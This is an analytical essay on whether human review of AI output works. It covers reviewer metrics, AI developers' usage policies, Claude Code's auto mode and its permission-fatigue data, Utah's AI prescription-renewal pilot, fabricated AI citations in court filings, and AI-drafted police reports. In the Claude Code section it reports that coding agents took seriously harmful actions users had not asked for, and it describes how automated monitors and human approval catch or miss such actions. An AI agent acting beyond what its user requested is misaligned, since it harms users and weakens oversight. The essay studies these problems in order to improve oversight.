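In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city's inspectors caught about 6% of them, a worse rate than the doctors who reviewed faulty AI drafts achieved in Biro's experiment. DLA Piper reports that city staff did not use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

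The department also depended on complaints and received very few, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Candidates can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. In the auditors' tests, 75% of calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so candidates who did suspect something might not have got through. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and plans to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

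New York's rule concerns how much weight a score carries, not the quality of anyone's review, so this record doesn't show that employers faked their reviews. But under both New York's rule and California's definition, the company itself holds the information that determines whether it is covered. Critics of California's rules cited New York for this reason, and the evidence supports their concern. California can at least learn from the Comptroller's audit before its own rules apply.

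From October 2027, Connecticut's SB5 will require employers to give notice when a tool's output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. Cunningham and Witt explain that the law doesn't require bias audits, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination. That gives employers a reason to test their tools and keep the results, a reason that New York's law arguably took away. But employers get no similar credit for showing that their reviewers catch mistakes.

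### What an inspector could measure

An inspector who didn't want to rely on job descriptions could ask how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they change the output, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

| Measure | What it shows best | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Reviews too short to be real | Keep items open, or delay the "approve" button |
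| Change rate | Reviewers who never change anything | Make trivial edits, or set a quota |
| Planted errors caught | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | Plant easy errors, or warn the reviewers |

**Time per item.** Review times are easy to collect, and very short ones are hard to justify. A two-page CV of 800 words takes more than three minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so reading 500 of them would take about 28 hours. If a recruiter signed 500 decisions in a seven-hour day, she spent an average of at most 50 seconds on each. An inspector could work this out from the payroll and the number of decisions, without trusting the software's clock. A company could inflate the software's times by keeping each application open longer, but it couldn't add hours to the recruiter's day without paying for them or falsifying its records.

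Long review times are much weaker evidence, and a strict minimum time would penalise experienced reviewers who know where to look. Companies would probably treat the minimum as a target.

**Change rate.** The warning about reviewers who routinely agree with software suggests counting how often they change its output. The trouble is that the right number depends on how often the software is wrong. With *e* for the software's error rate and *c* for the catch rate, as before, and *f* for the share of correct outputs that reviewers alter, the change rate is

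*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In an invented example, three recruiters each check 1,000 AI summaries of job applications and change 45 of them. The first recruiter's software gets 5% of summaries wrong, and the recruiter catches 90% of the errors and leaves the correct summaries alone. The second recruiter's software gets 20% wrong, and the recruiter catches only 22.5% of the errors. The third recruiter changes 45 summaries at random, and so catches about 4.5% of the errors, whatever the software's error rate. All three have a change rate of 4.5%, so a regulator couldn't tell them apart by that rate alone. A quota for changes would make things worse, because it would push careful reviewers with good software to alter summaries that were already right.

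A change rate of zero can still be informative. If software gets 5% of summaries wrong, a recruiter who catches half the errors should correct about one summary in 40. She would have roughly an 8% chance of finding nothing to correct in 100 summaries, but less than a 1% chance in 200. An inspector who saw no changes in 200 summaries would have good reason to ask how she had reviewed them, if someone had independently measured the 5% error rate.

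**Planting errors** is the only one of the three methods that measures the catch rate directly, and the experiments with doctors used it too. But whoever chooses the errors can largely determine the score. Suppose recruiters catch 95% of misspelled names but only 30% of summaries that omit relevant work experience. If the employer plants four misspellings for every omission, its recruiters will catch 82% of the errors. If the software actually makes four omissions for every misspelling, the same recruiters will catch 43% of its errors.

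A regulator could reduce this problem by supplying the errors itself and not announcing when they will appear. It could choose a realistic mix of errors by having independent experts recheck a random sample of outputs that the reviewers had already approved. The Comptroller's auditors did something similar when they re-examined the city's 32 companies. Rechecking also shows directly how many mistakes still get through, but it costs far more per item than reading a log and would be a heavy burden for a small employer.

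Article 50(4), California's regulations, the GDPR, the UK Act and Local Law 144 don't require any of these measurements. California's regulator came closest when it told commenters that reviewers must devote the necessary time. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist includes testing reviewers with planted errors, but it is voluntary. Green's proposal that agencies prove oversight works before they use an algorithm would have required similar measurements.

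However, airports already use planted errors. Their software inserts an image of a fictional weapon into an X-ray of real luggage and tells the operator straight afterwards that the weapon wasn't there. EU aviation security rules set standards for this software. An employer's system could similarly insert false statements into summaries of applications, then point them out to the reviewer straight afterwards.

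## How AI companies draw the line, and how review changes with use

AI developers, as well as legislatures, decide when a person has to review AI output. Many drafting tools run on a model that the vendor rents from a developer such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies set conditions on what customers may do with their models and require human review for some purposes. These conditions apply even in places that have no AI law, and a developer can change them quickly. OpenAI announced its latest conditions on 21 October 2026 and put them into effect 30 days later.

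### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra conditions for recommendations about individuals in 11 areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the authority to change it, the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence if the law requires one for that work.

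OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bans customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It gives 12 examples of such areas, many of which are also on the EU's list of high-risk purposes. A separate rule bans building tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
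|---|---|---|
| Uses that need a person | Recommendations in 11 listed areas | High-stakes actions in sensitive areas, and tailored advice that requires a licence |
| Who that person is | Someone qualified in the field | Anyone for actions, a licensed professional for advice |
| What the person does | Reviews meaningfully, with authority to change the output | Not defined |
| Notice to the person affected | Required, even after review | Not in the usage policies |
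| Decisions in policing and criminal justice | Banned, including suggestions | Only with OpenAI's approval |
| Penalties | Warning, or limited, suspended or terminated access | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right to appeal |

Advice about halving a dose of blood-pressure tablets falls within Anthropic's medical category. A clinic may let Claude draft a reply to a patient if a doctor reviews it before it goes out, but may not have the draft sent automatically if no doctor objects within an hour. The clinic must also tell the patient that AI was used, whereas California's AB 3030 does not require this notice if a provider has read and reviewed the message. OpenAI's rules probably also forbid sending a reply that no doctor has seen. They are less clear about the one-hour delay, since a doctor who could have objected has arguably had some involvement.

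Anthropic's review requirement doesn't cover internal drafting and summarising unless the output is itself the recommendation delivered. An official who asks Claude to summarise a disability claim and then decides the case herself may therefore fall outside the requirement, even if she refuses the claim because the summary left something out. Anthropic also waives review for certain decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit. This is sensible if review is meant to protect the person affected, since an insurer worried about overpaying can arrange its own checks.

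Both companies' rules cover business customers. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* was more lenient, limiting these requirements to output that consumers see and excluding dealings between businesses. An employer that used Claude to rank applicants for its own recruiters could have argued that no consumer saw the ranking. The current policy applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, and it explicitly covers ranking job candidates.

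OpenAI's wording on professional advice has become looser. An older version required "review by a qualified professional", according to *API usage policy*, a forum post in which the developer of a medical chat app asked whether a professional had to review its messages. The newer wording, "appropriate involvement", could mean that a doctor approves every message, or only that a doctor helped design the app.

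### Who has to provide the review

Both companies leave their customers to find and pay the reviewer. Anthropic makes the qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of whatever the customer delivers. *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, Anthropic's help page for businesses, calls safety a shared responsibility and describes committed partners as "a second line of defense".

Critics see this as developers protecting themselves. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* says disclaimers and usage terms shift liability to users. Muldowney and Bender, in *ChatGPT gave you bad medical advice*, objected to OpenAI's October 2025 wording, which banned the "provision" of tailored medical or legal advice without a professional involved. A patient who asked ChatGPT about her own tablets could have been breaking that rule. The current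 version is aimed at people who build or offer tools for others, so the duty now falls mainly on clinics and software vendors.

There is a fair case for making the clinic responsible for review, since it employs the doctors and has the patient's chart, and the developer does not. But the developer can't easily find out whether the clinic's doctors do the work. Anthropic monitors how people use its models, but its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that a system that looks autonomous from the company's side may have "human review downstream that we cannot observe". For the same reason, Anthropic can't see when a doctor approves drafts without reading them. Cutting off access is a credible threat against an app that openly offers AI diagnoses with no clinician on staff, but a weak one against a clinic whose doctors only skim the drafts. Neither company requires customers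 to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

### How approval becomes automatic in software development

The best data on how review changes over time come from programming. A coding agent uses a language model to write code, edit files and run commands to complete a task. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, so it was assistive by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

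Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly every command may have been safe. The settings people choose are more revealing. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a request, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

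Approval also becomes more automatic with experience. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of this difference may come from people eventually changing a default they never liked, and people who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

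Anthropic then followed its users toward less review. On 14 August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a second piece of AI software checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves. But an assistive tool bought in July could have become autonomous by September without the customer changing any settings.

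Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Doctors may relax in a similar way after a run of good drafts.

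The testers would also have added little as a backup. The software let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers refused six of them, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also benefits commercially when people leave its agent running. Its data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model did the grading. I would still be surprised if careful approval of every command were common.

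 To match the software, programmers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did.

However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. A plan is short, and it arrives when the user already has an opinion about what she wants. Many rejections are probably about preference rather than mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Still, it suggests that people engage more with a few decisions they care about than with hundreds of routine requests.

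Google also says people still take part in the work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by the following spring, with human developers reviewing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It concludes that parts of this work are becoming automated but that "humans remain involved".

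A programmer can be involved in a change without reviewing it, for example by telling the model to try another approach but never reading the resulting code. Google's statement that developers review the AI's code also doesn't show how closely they read it.

The amount of code to review is also growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. If each engineer's review hours had stayed the same, each line would get an eighth of the time. Automated tests can make up some of the difference by running the code to check whether it works.

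### Supervising the work instead of approving each step

A person can also oversee software by watching it work and interrupting when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, experienced users approved fewer individual actions than new users but interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next stop. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

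The argument is strongest when attention is scarce. Suppose a programmer has 30 minutes to oversee 200 commands. If she approves each one, she has nine seconds per command. If software picks out the ten riskiest, she has three minutes for each. She can't catch errors in the other 190, but at nine seconds each she probably wouldn't have caught many.

The Decoder interpreted the same study more sceptically, noting that experienced users give Claude much more freedom without intervening much more often. Users' reasons for interrupting support some of that doubt. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Long turns also make supervision harder. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand had grown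 to more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

Supervision suits work in which a person can notice a mistake and undo it in time. Programmers can test code before release and restore an earlier version. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A reply to a patient may also be impossible to undo, because she may halve her dose that evening. Anthropic also acknowledges that checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Its findings are therefore a good reason not to require approval of every command in a coding session, but they offer little support for letting software send medical advice while a doctor monitors it.

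Anthropic's usage policy makes a similar distinction. It requires medical advice to be reviewed before delivery, but for a robot moving through a shared space it requires a qualified person who can watch the robot and stop it at any time. The customer must also build in limits, such as a maximum speed or force, that work independently of the model.

### Utah's staged move to autonomous prescription renewals

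Claude Code's users loosened their own review one setting at a time. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy can instead be a deliberate design decision, separate from a system's capability. Utah's agreement with the company Doctronic is an unusually clear example, because the state specified in advance how doctors would hand over approval of repeat prescriptions.

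The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, confirms that doctors first review every renewal in advance, then every renewal afterwards, and finally only a random sample. Doctronic has to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to each new phase.

Accounts differ on the size of the first phase. Healthesystems describes it as the first 250 patients, while two law firm publications, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), put it at 250 renewals in each drug class. The difference matters because 250 is a small sample. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes doctors catch every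 dangerous renewal. If they catch half, it rises to about 2.4%.

The state allows the AI only to renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and patients still have to see a doctor regularly, in person or remotely. For each renewal, it must ask about new side effects, allergies and other medicines, and pass anything complex or contradictory to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. If the woman with the dizzy spells tried to renew her tablets, the system should refer her to a doctor, and it couldn't halve her dose in any phase.

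These limits make later review easier to defend than it would be for a drafted reply. Most of these patients have taken the drug before, so a doctor who spots a mistake the next day can often phone the patient before the mistake does much harm. The state can learn from a random sample how often the system goes wrong, but sampling doesn't protect the patients whose renewals nobody reviews.

The agreement puts much of the financial risk on Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to have the financial resources to run the service responsibly and to cover the state office and the licensing division against claims arising from it. The general terms set no amount of insurance. Patients keep their existing legal remedies. Doctronic must tell them they are dealing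 with AI and how to complain to the state, and must send the state monthly reports on how often its doctors agree with the software. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time. It lasts 12 months, so without an extension it should expire around the start of 2027.

### Results and objections in Utah

When the pilot began, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. In the pilot's first five months, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The two figures measure different things, but the lower one is more relevant to the later phases. If doctors would disagree with nine renewals in 100 but eventually check only a tenth of all renewals, about eight of those nine will go out unchecked.

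Many of those disagreements may be harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about 24-hour access, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories. It plans to measure most benefits in later phases, after doctors have stopped approving renewals in advance.

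On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that the state had not consulted the board before going ahead. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic replied that it was following the process as designed, with doctors overseeing every prescription in the first phase.

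The state refused the next day, saying that practising medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every refill. That is a reasonable answer to a demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the board's main worry about what happens when doctors stop reviewing every refill. In the Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, the senator who sponsored the law behind the pilot cited the principle of "doctor, not device" and said that automation would support human judgement without replacing it. His claim also fails to account for the third phase, when most renewals will involve no human judgement at the time.

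The cost of doctors' time will make it hard to go back to doctor review. Dinsmore gives the price of a renewal as $4. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour (an invented figure), two minutes of review would use up the whole fee. Doctronic can afford that during a trial, but probably not in a permanent service at the same price. The state says it has no financial interest in the outcome and can cancel the pilot whenever it misses its safety benchmarks. It has also invited the board to examine how often the doctors and the AI agree. The board could learn more by asking Doctronic to slip some unsafe renewals into the first phase, block them from reaching a pharmacy, and count how many its doctors stop.

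## Who answers for an error that a reviewer missed

If an unsafe prescription renewal gets past Doctronic's doctors, Utah's agreement puts much of the financial risk on the company. Most drafting tools have no such agreement, so the professional who signed the draft usually answers for its errors. Supporters of lighter rules expect the risk of being held responsible to make professionals read drafts carefully. Law and policing are good places to test this because both professions now use AI to write documents and already punish people for signing false ones.

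### What a lawyer's signature promises

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers who file a document to ensure that evidence supports its factual claims and that existing law or a nonfrivolous argument supports its legal claims. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* explains that the American Bar Association's model rules also forbid lawyers from making statements to a court that they know are false. Neither rule makes an exception for software-generated text. In April 2026 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Farris* that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", according to AEI's *A ceaseless struggle stopping attorneys from citing fake AI generated content*.

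The best-known breach is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim, and their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and severally, so the court could collect the whole sum from any of them. According to Charlotin's public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, he did so partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of admitting the mistake.

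One of the two cases in the English High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) involved a trainee barrister who cited five non-existent decisions for a homeless man seeking temporary housing. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, the trainee drafted a reply dismissing them as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI, and the court never established whether she had. It reasoned that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt of court. It chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and others might have failed to train and supervise her.

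In the second case, a businessman suing for £89.4 million researched the law himself with AI and other online tools, and his solicitor filed the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that don't exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the application.

The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even when somebody else did the research. One such source, the National Archives' collection of judgments, is free. Penalties range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases of deliberate deception, referral to the police. The court also concluded that more guidance alone would not be enough.

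Some recent penalties are much heavier than the fine in *Mata*. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer over four invented cases and her neglect of other clients. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the lawyer filed 1,395 pages of other case law when a federal judge asked for the four cases. In New York, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. An Ontario lawyer has to pay $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure in Canada.

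But a lawyer can't easily predict the penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which one judge found "an astonishing number" of wrong and even hallucinated citations in a brief, while the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

Courts have also begun to blame lawyers for missing the other side's fake citations. ABA Journal describes a California dispute over custody of a dog in which one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without checking them, then copied both into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court refused to help the losing owner because his own lawyer had drafted the order. Another California court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations, but denied the other side its legal fees because it hadn't spotted the fabrications.

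### What 2,334 cases can show about deterrence

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database that mainly covers rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It held 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

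Those figures look like a failure of deterrence, but several things affect them. Let *u* be the number of filings that people write with AI and *d* the share of faulty filings that a court notices and writes about. With *e* for the share of drafts containing a fake citation and *c* for the catch rate, as before, the number of recorded cases is

*u* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *d*.

If penalties make lawyers check more carefully, *c* rises. But recorded cases might still increase if lawyers also use AI for more filings. Suppose AI-assisted filings grow from 100,000 to 400,000 a year while recorded cases grow from 100 to 200 (these figures are invented). The rate of recorded cases per AI-assisted filing has then halved.

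A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew by 20% over that time, recorded cases per filing fell by about a third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models, which would mean that *e* fell, rather than that fear of punishment raised *c*.

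The latest figures will probably rise, too. Subtracting the later quarters from November's total leaves 1,406 cases from before April. The database held only 49 more than that on 17 May, halfway through a quarter that eventually had 435 cases. The most likely explanation is that Charlotin finds many rulings weeks or months after courts issue them. The 117 cases he had for the fourth quarter by late November are therefore weak evidence of a further fall.

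Errors may also be getting harder to notice, which would lower *d*. According to AEI, a federal appeals court observed that the problem is shifting from invented cases towards false quotations and misstatements of real ones. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing didn't exist, then removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed the error.

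People representing themselves account for most of the American cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Willison (2025) quotes. They have no law licence to lose, so the total number of cases is a particularly poor test of professional liability.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, reports about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, but the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 exclude errors that nobody noticed. Researchers have better estimates for scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone. A court system could similarly check every citation in a random sample of lawyers' filings.

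In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court adopted a rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Someone could measure the rule's effect by comparing samples of filings from before and after it with samples from a state that has no such rule. Until then, the database shows that the threat of punishment hasn't eliminated fake citations, but not how many it has prevented.

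### How Draft One writes a police report

A reviewer's mistakes should be easier to catch in law than in most professions, because the opposing side can look up a citation and has a reason to do so. Mistakes in a police report are probably harder to catch, because few people saw the events it describes and most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea before anyone questions the officer under oath.

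Axon, the main American supplier of police body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in details where the software has left bracketed gaps, edits the text and signs to confirm that it's accurate. The tool is therefore assistive, and the officer has an advantage over most reviewers because she was present at the events described.

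The tool's original version worked only from sound. Suppose an officer shouts "Stop reaching!" at a man who is raising his hands. The model has no video of his hands, so it may write that he reached for his pocket. The officer may have believed this at the time, in which case the draft repeats her mistake in neutral prose.

The evidence that Draft One saves time is weaker than Axon's marketing suggests. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and reported in 2024 that it didn't make officers significantly faster at writing reports. In Axon's published blind comparison, raters judged AI-assisted reports at least as good as officers' own for completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. But a neutral, coherent report can still be wrong, and only a comparison with the footage would show how often officers miss errors.

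Axon's safeguards include the bracketed gaps and the officer's confirmation. Police departments can also restrict the tool to minor incidents, or have it insert obviously false sentences that the officer must remove before finishing. These sentences are a form of planted error, but because they are obvious, they mainly test whether the officer has read the text at all. Police in Heber City, Utah, accidentally got a similarly easy test when AI report software picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog.

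In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police they would not accept AI-written reports for the time being. They were worried about a less obvious kind of error, and described a report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. Even if the rest of such a report were accurate, a defence lawyer would reasonably ask what else the officer who signed it had missed.

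### Why the first draft matters in court

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One didn't keep its original drafts. Once an officer had moved the text into the final report, nobody could tell which sentences the software had written. An Axon product manager had explained that the company chose not to keep the drafts in order to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches".

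California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to have a policy under which every report written wholly or partly with AI discloses that fact and names the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that she has reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI used. A 2025 Utah law also requires disclosure and an officer's certification.

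Suppose the man who raised his hands goes to trial, and the video contradicts the signed report. The draft can show where the mistake came from:

| First draft | Signed report | What a court could infer |
|---|---|---|
| He raised his hands | He reached for his pocket | The officer added the claim and can explain why |
| He reached for his pocket | He reached for his pocket | The software wrote it, and the officer agreed or didn't notice |
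| He reached for his pocket | He raised his hands | The officer caught the error |
| Not kept | He reached for his pocket | Nothing about where the claim came from |

Without the draft, an officer who lied could blame the software, and an officer who made an honest mistake couldn't prove it was honest. The draft also matters because officers often reread their reports before testifying months later, and by then an officer may sincerely remember a movement that the software supplied.

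Axon's worry about disclosure has some basis, since a defence lawyer could exaggerate the importance of trivial differences between the draft and the final report. SB 524 partly addresses this by providing that a draft is not the officer's statement. Storing the text costs far less than storing the video.

An English case suggests that agencies should also keep the instructions given to the software. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal dismissed the offender's challenge to his sentence but condemned the practice, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s reporting. A first draft of the statement might have looked sincere on its own, but the instruction showed what the officer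 wanted from it.

Written records also exposed an error by the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to keep prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. Her written reasons cited a nonexistent case three times, and her superior confirmed the decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) says the boy's lawyers found the fake case only after the service disclosed those reasons in October. The *Guardian* understood that it came from an AI answer in an internet search. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome.

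*Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, states that the service already required a person to check AI results. The error went unnoticed despite this rule and the superior's approval, until a defence lawyer who had the document caught it. It was the service's second known incident of this kind in 2026.

Police officers also face less personal liability than lawyers do. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in a 2014 study of American police forces that officers personally paid about 0.02% of the money that people won in civil rights cases against them. Their employers paid nearly all the rest. Officers can still lose their jobs or face prosecution for lying, but those who review carelessly have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

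### Blame and control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warns that liability can also land on a person who could have done little to prevent the harm. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that operators of automated systems can similarly protect the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

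One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on them. But because of automation, they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and then they had to take over in an emergency. A doctor who has approved thousands of good drafts and misses one bad one is in a somewhat similar position.

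The main reply is that judges must be able to rely on a lawyer's signature. If a lawyer could excuse a fake case by blaming the software, a judge would have to check every citation herself. Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language, distinguishes carelessness, which implies haste, from uncritical reliance on invented authority, which "implies abdication". Elish's argument is weak in *Mata* because the lawyers had nearly complete control. They chose to use ChatGPT and had time to look up the cases, but didn't.

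The case for holding someone other than the reviewer responsible is stronger when someone else sets the reviewer's pace. The commentator Joe Patrice expects AI to push law firms from billing by the hour to billing by the item, and WYSU (2026) reports the concern that this could tempt lawyers to accept the first AI draft. A junior lawyer in such a firm might have to choose between checking properly and keeping her job. A police officer whose department requires her to use an AI tool, or a doctor with 80 drafts to approve before she goes home, has similarly little control over how long she can spend on each draft.

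Courts sometimes consider more than who signed a filing. In November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one AI-tainted brief, but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. This seems a reasonable compromise, although a lawyer who can't read a brief in time can refuse to sign it.

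The *Ayinde* case shows how records can protect a junior employee. A paralegal at the law centre appeared to have written the email that dismissed the fake cases. The centre then disclosed internal emails and notes showing that the barrister had drafted it and that the paralegal had sent it on her supervisor's instructions. The High Court cleared the paralegal completely and referred her supervisor to his regulator. Keeping the first draft of a police report could likewise protect an officer who has made an honest mistake.

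### Dividing liability among reviewer, employer and developer

If liability is meant to prevent errors, it should fall on people who can prevent them at a reasonable cost. These differ from one error to the next:

| Error | Who could most easily prevent it |
|---|---|
| A citation to a case that doesn't exist | The developer, by checking citations automatically, or the lawyer, by looking it up |
| A report that places an absent officer at the scene | The officer who was there |
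| A wrong dose that a doctor misses late in an evening of 80 drafts | The employer, by giving her fewer drafts or more time |
| Advice that ignores laboratory results the tool never receives | The developer and the clinic, by connecting the records |

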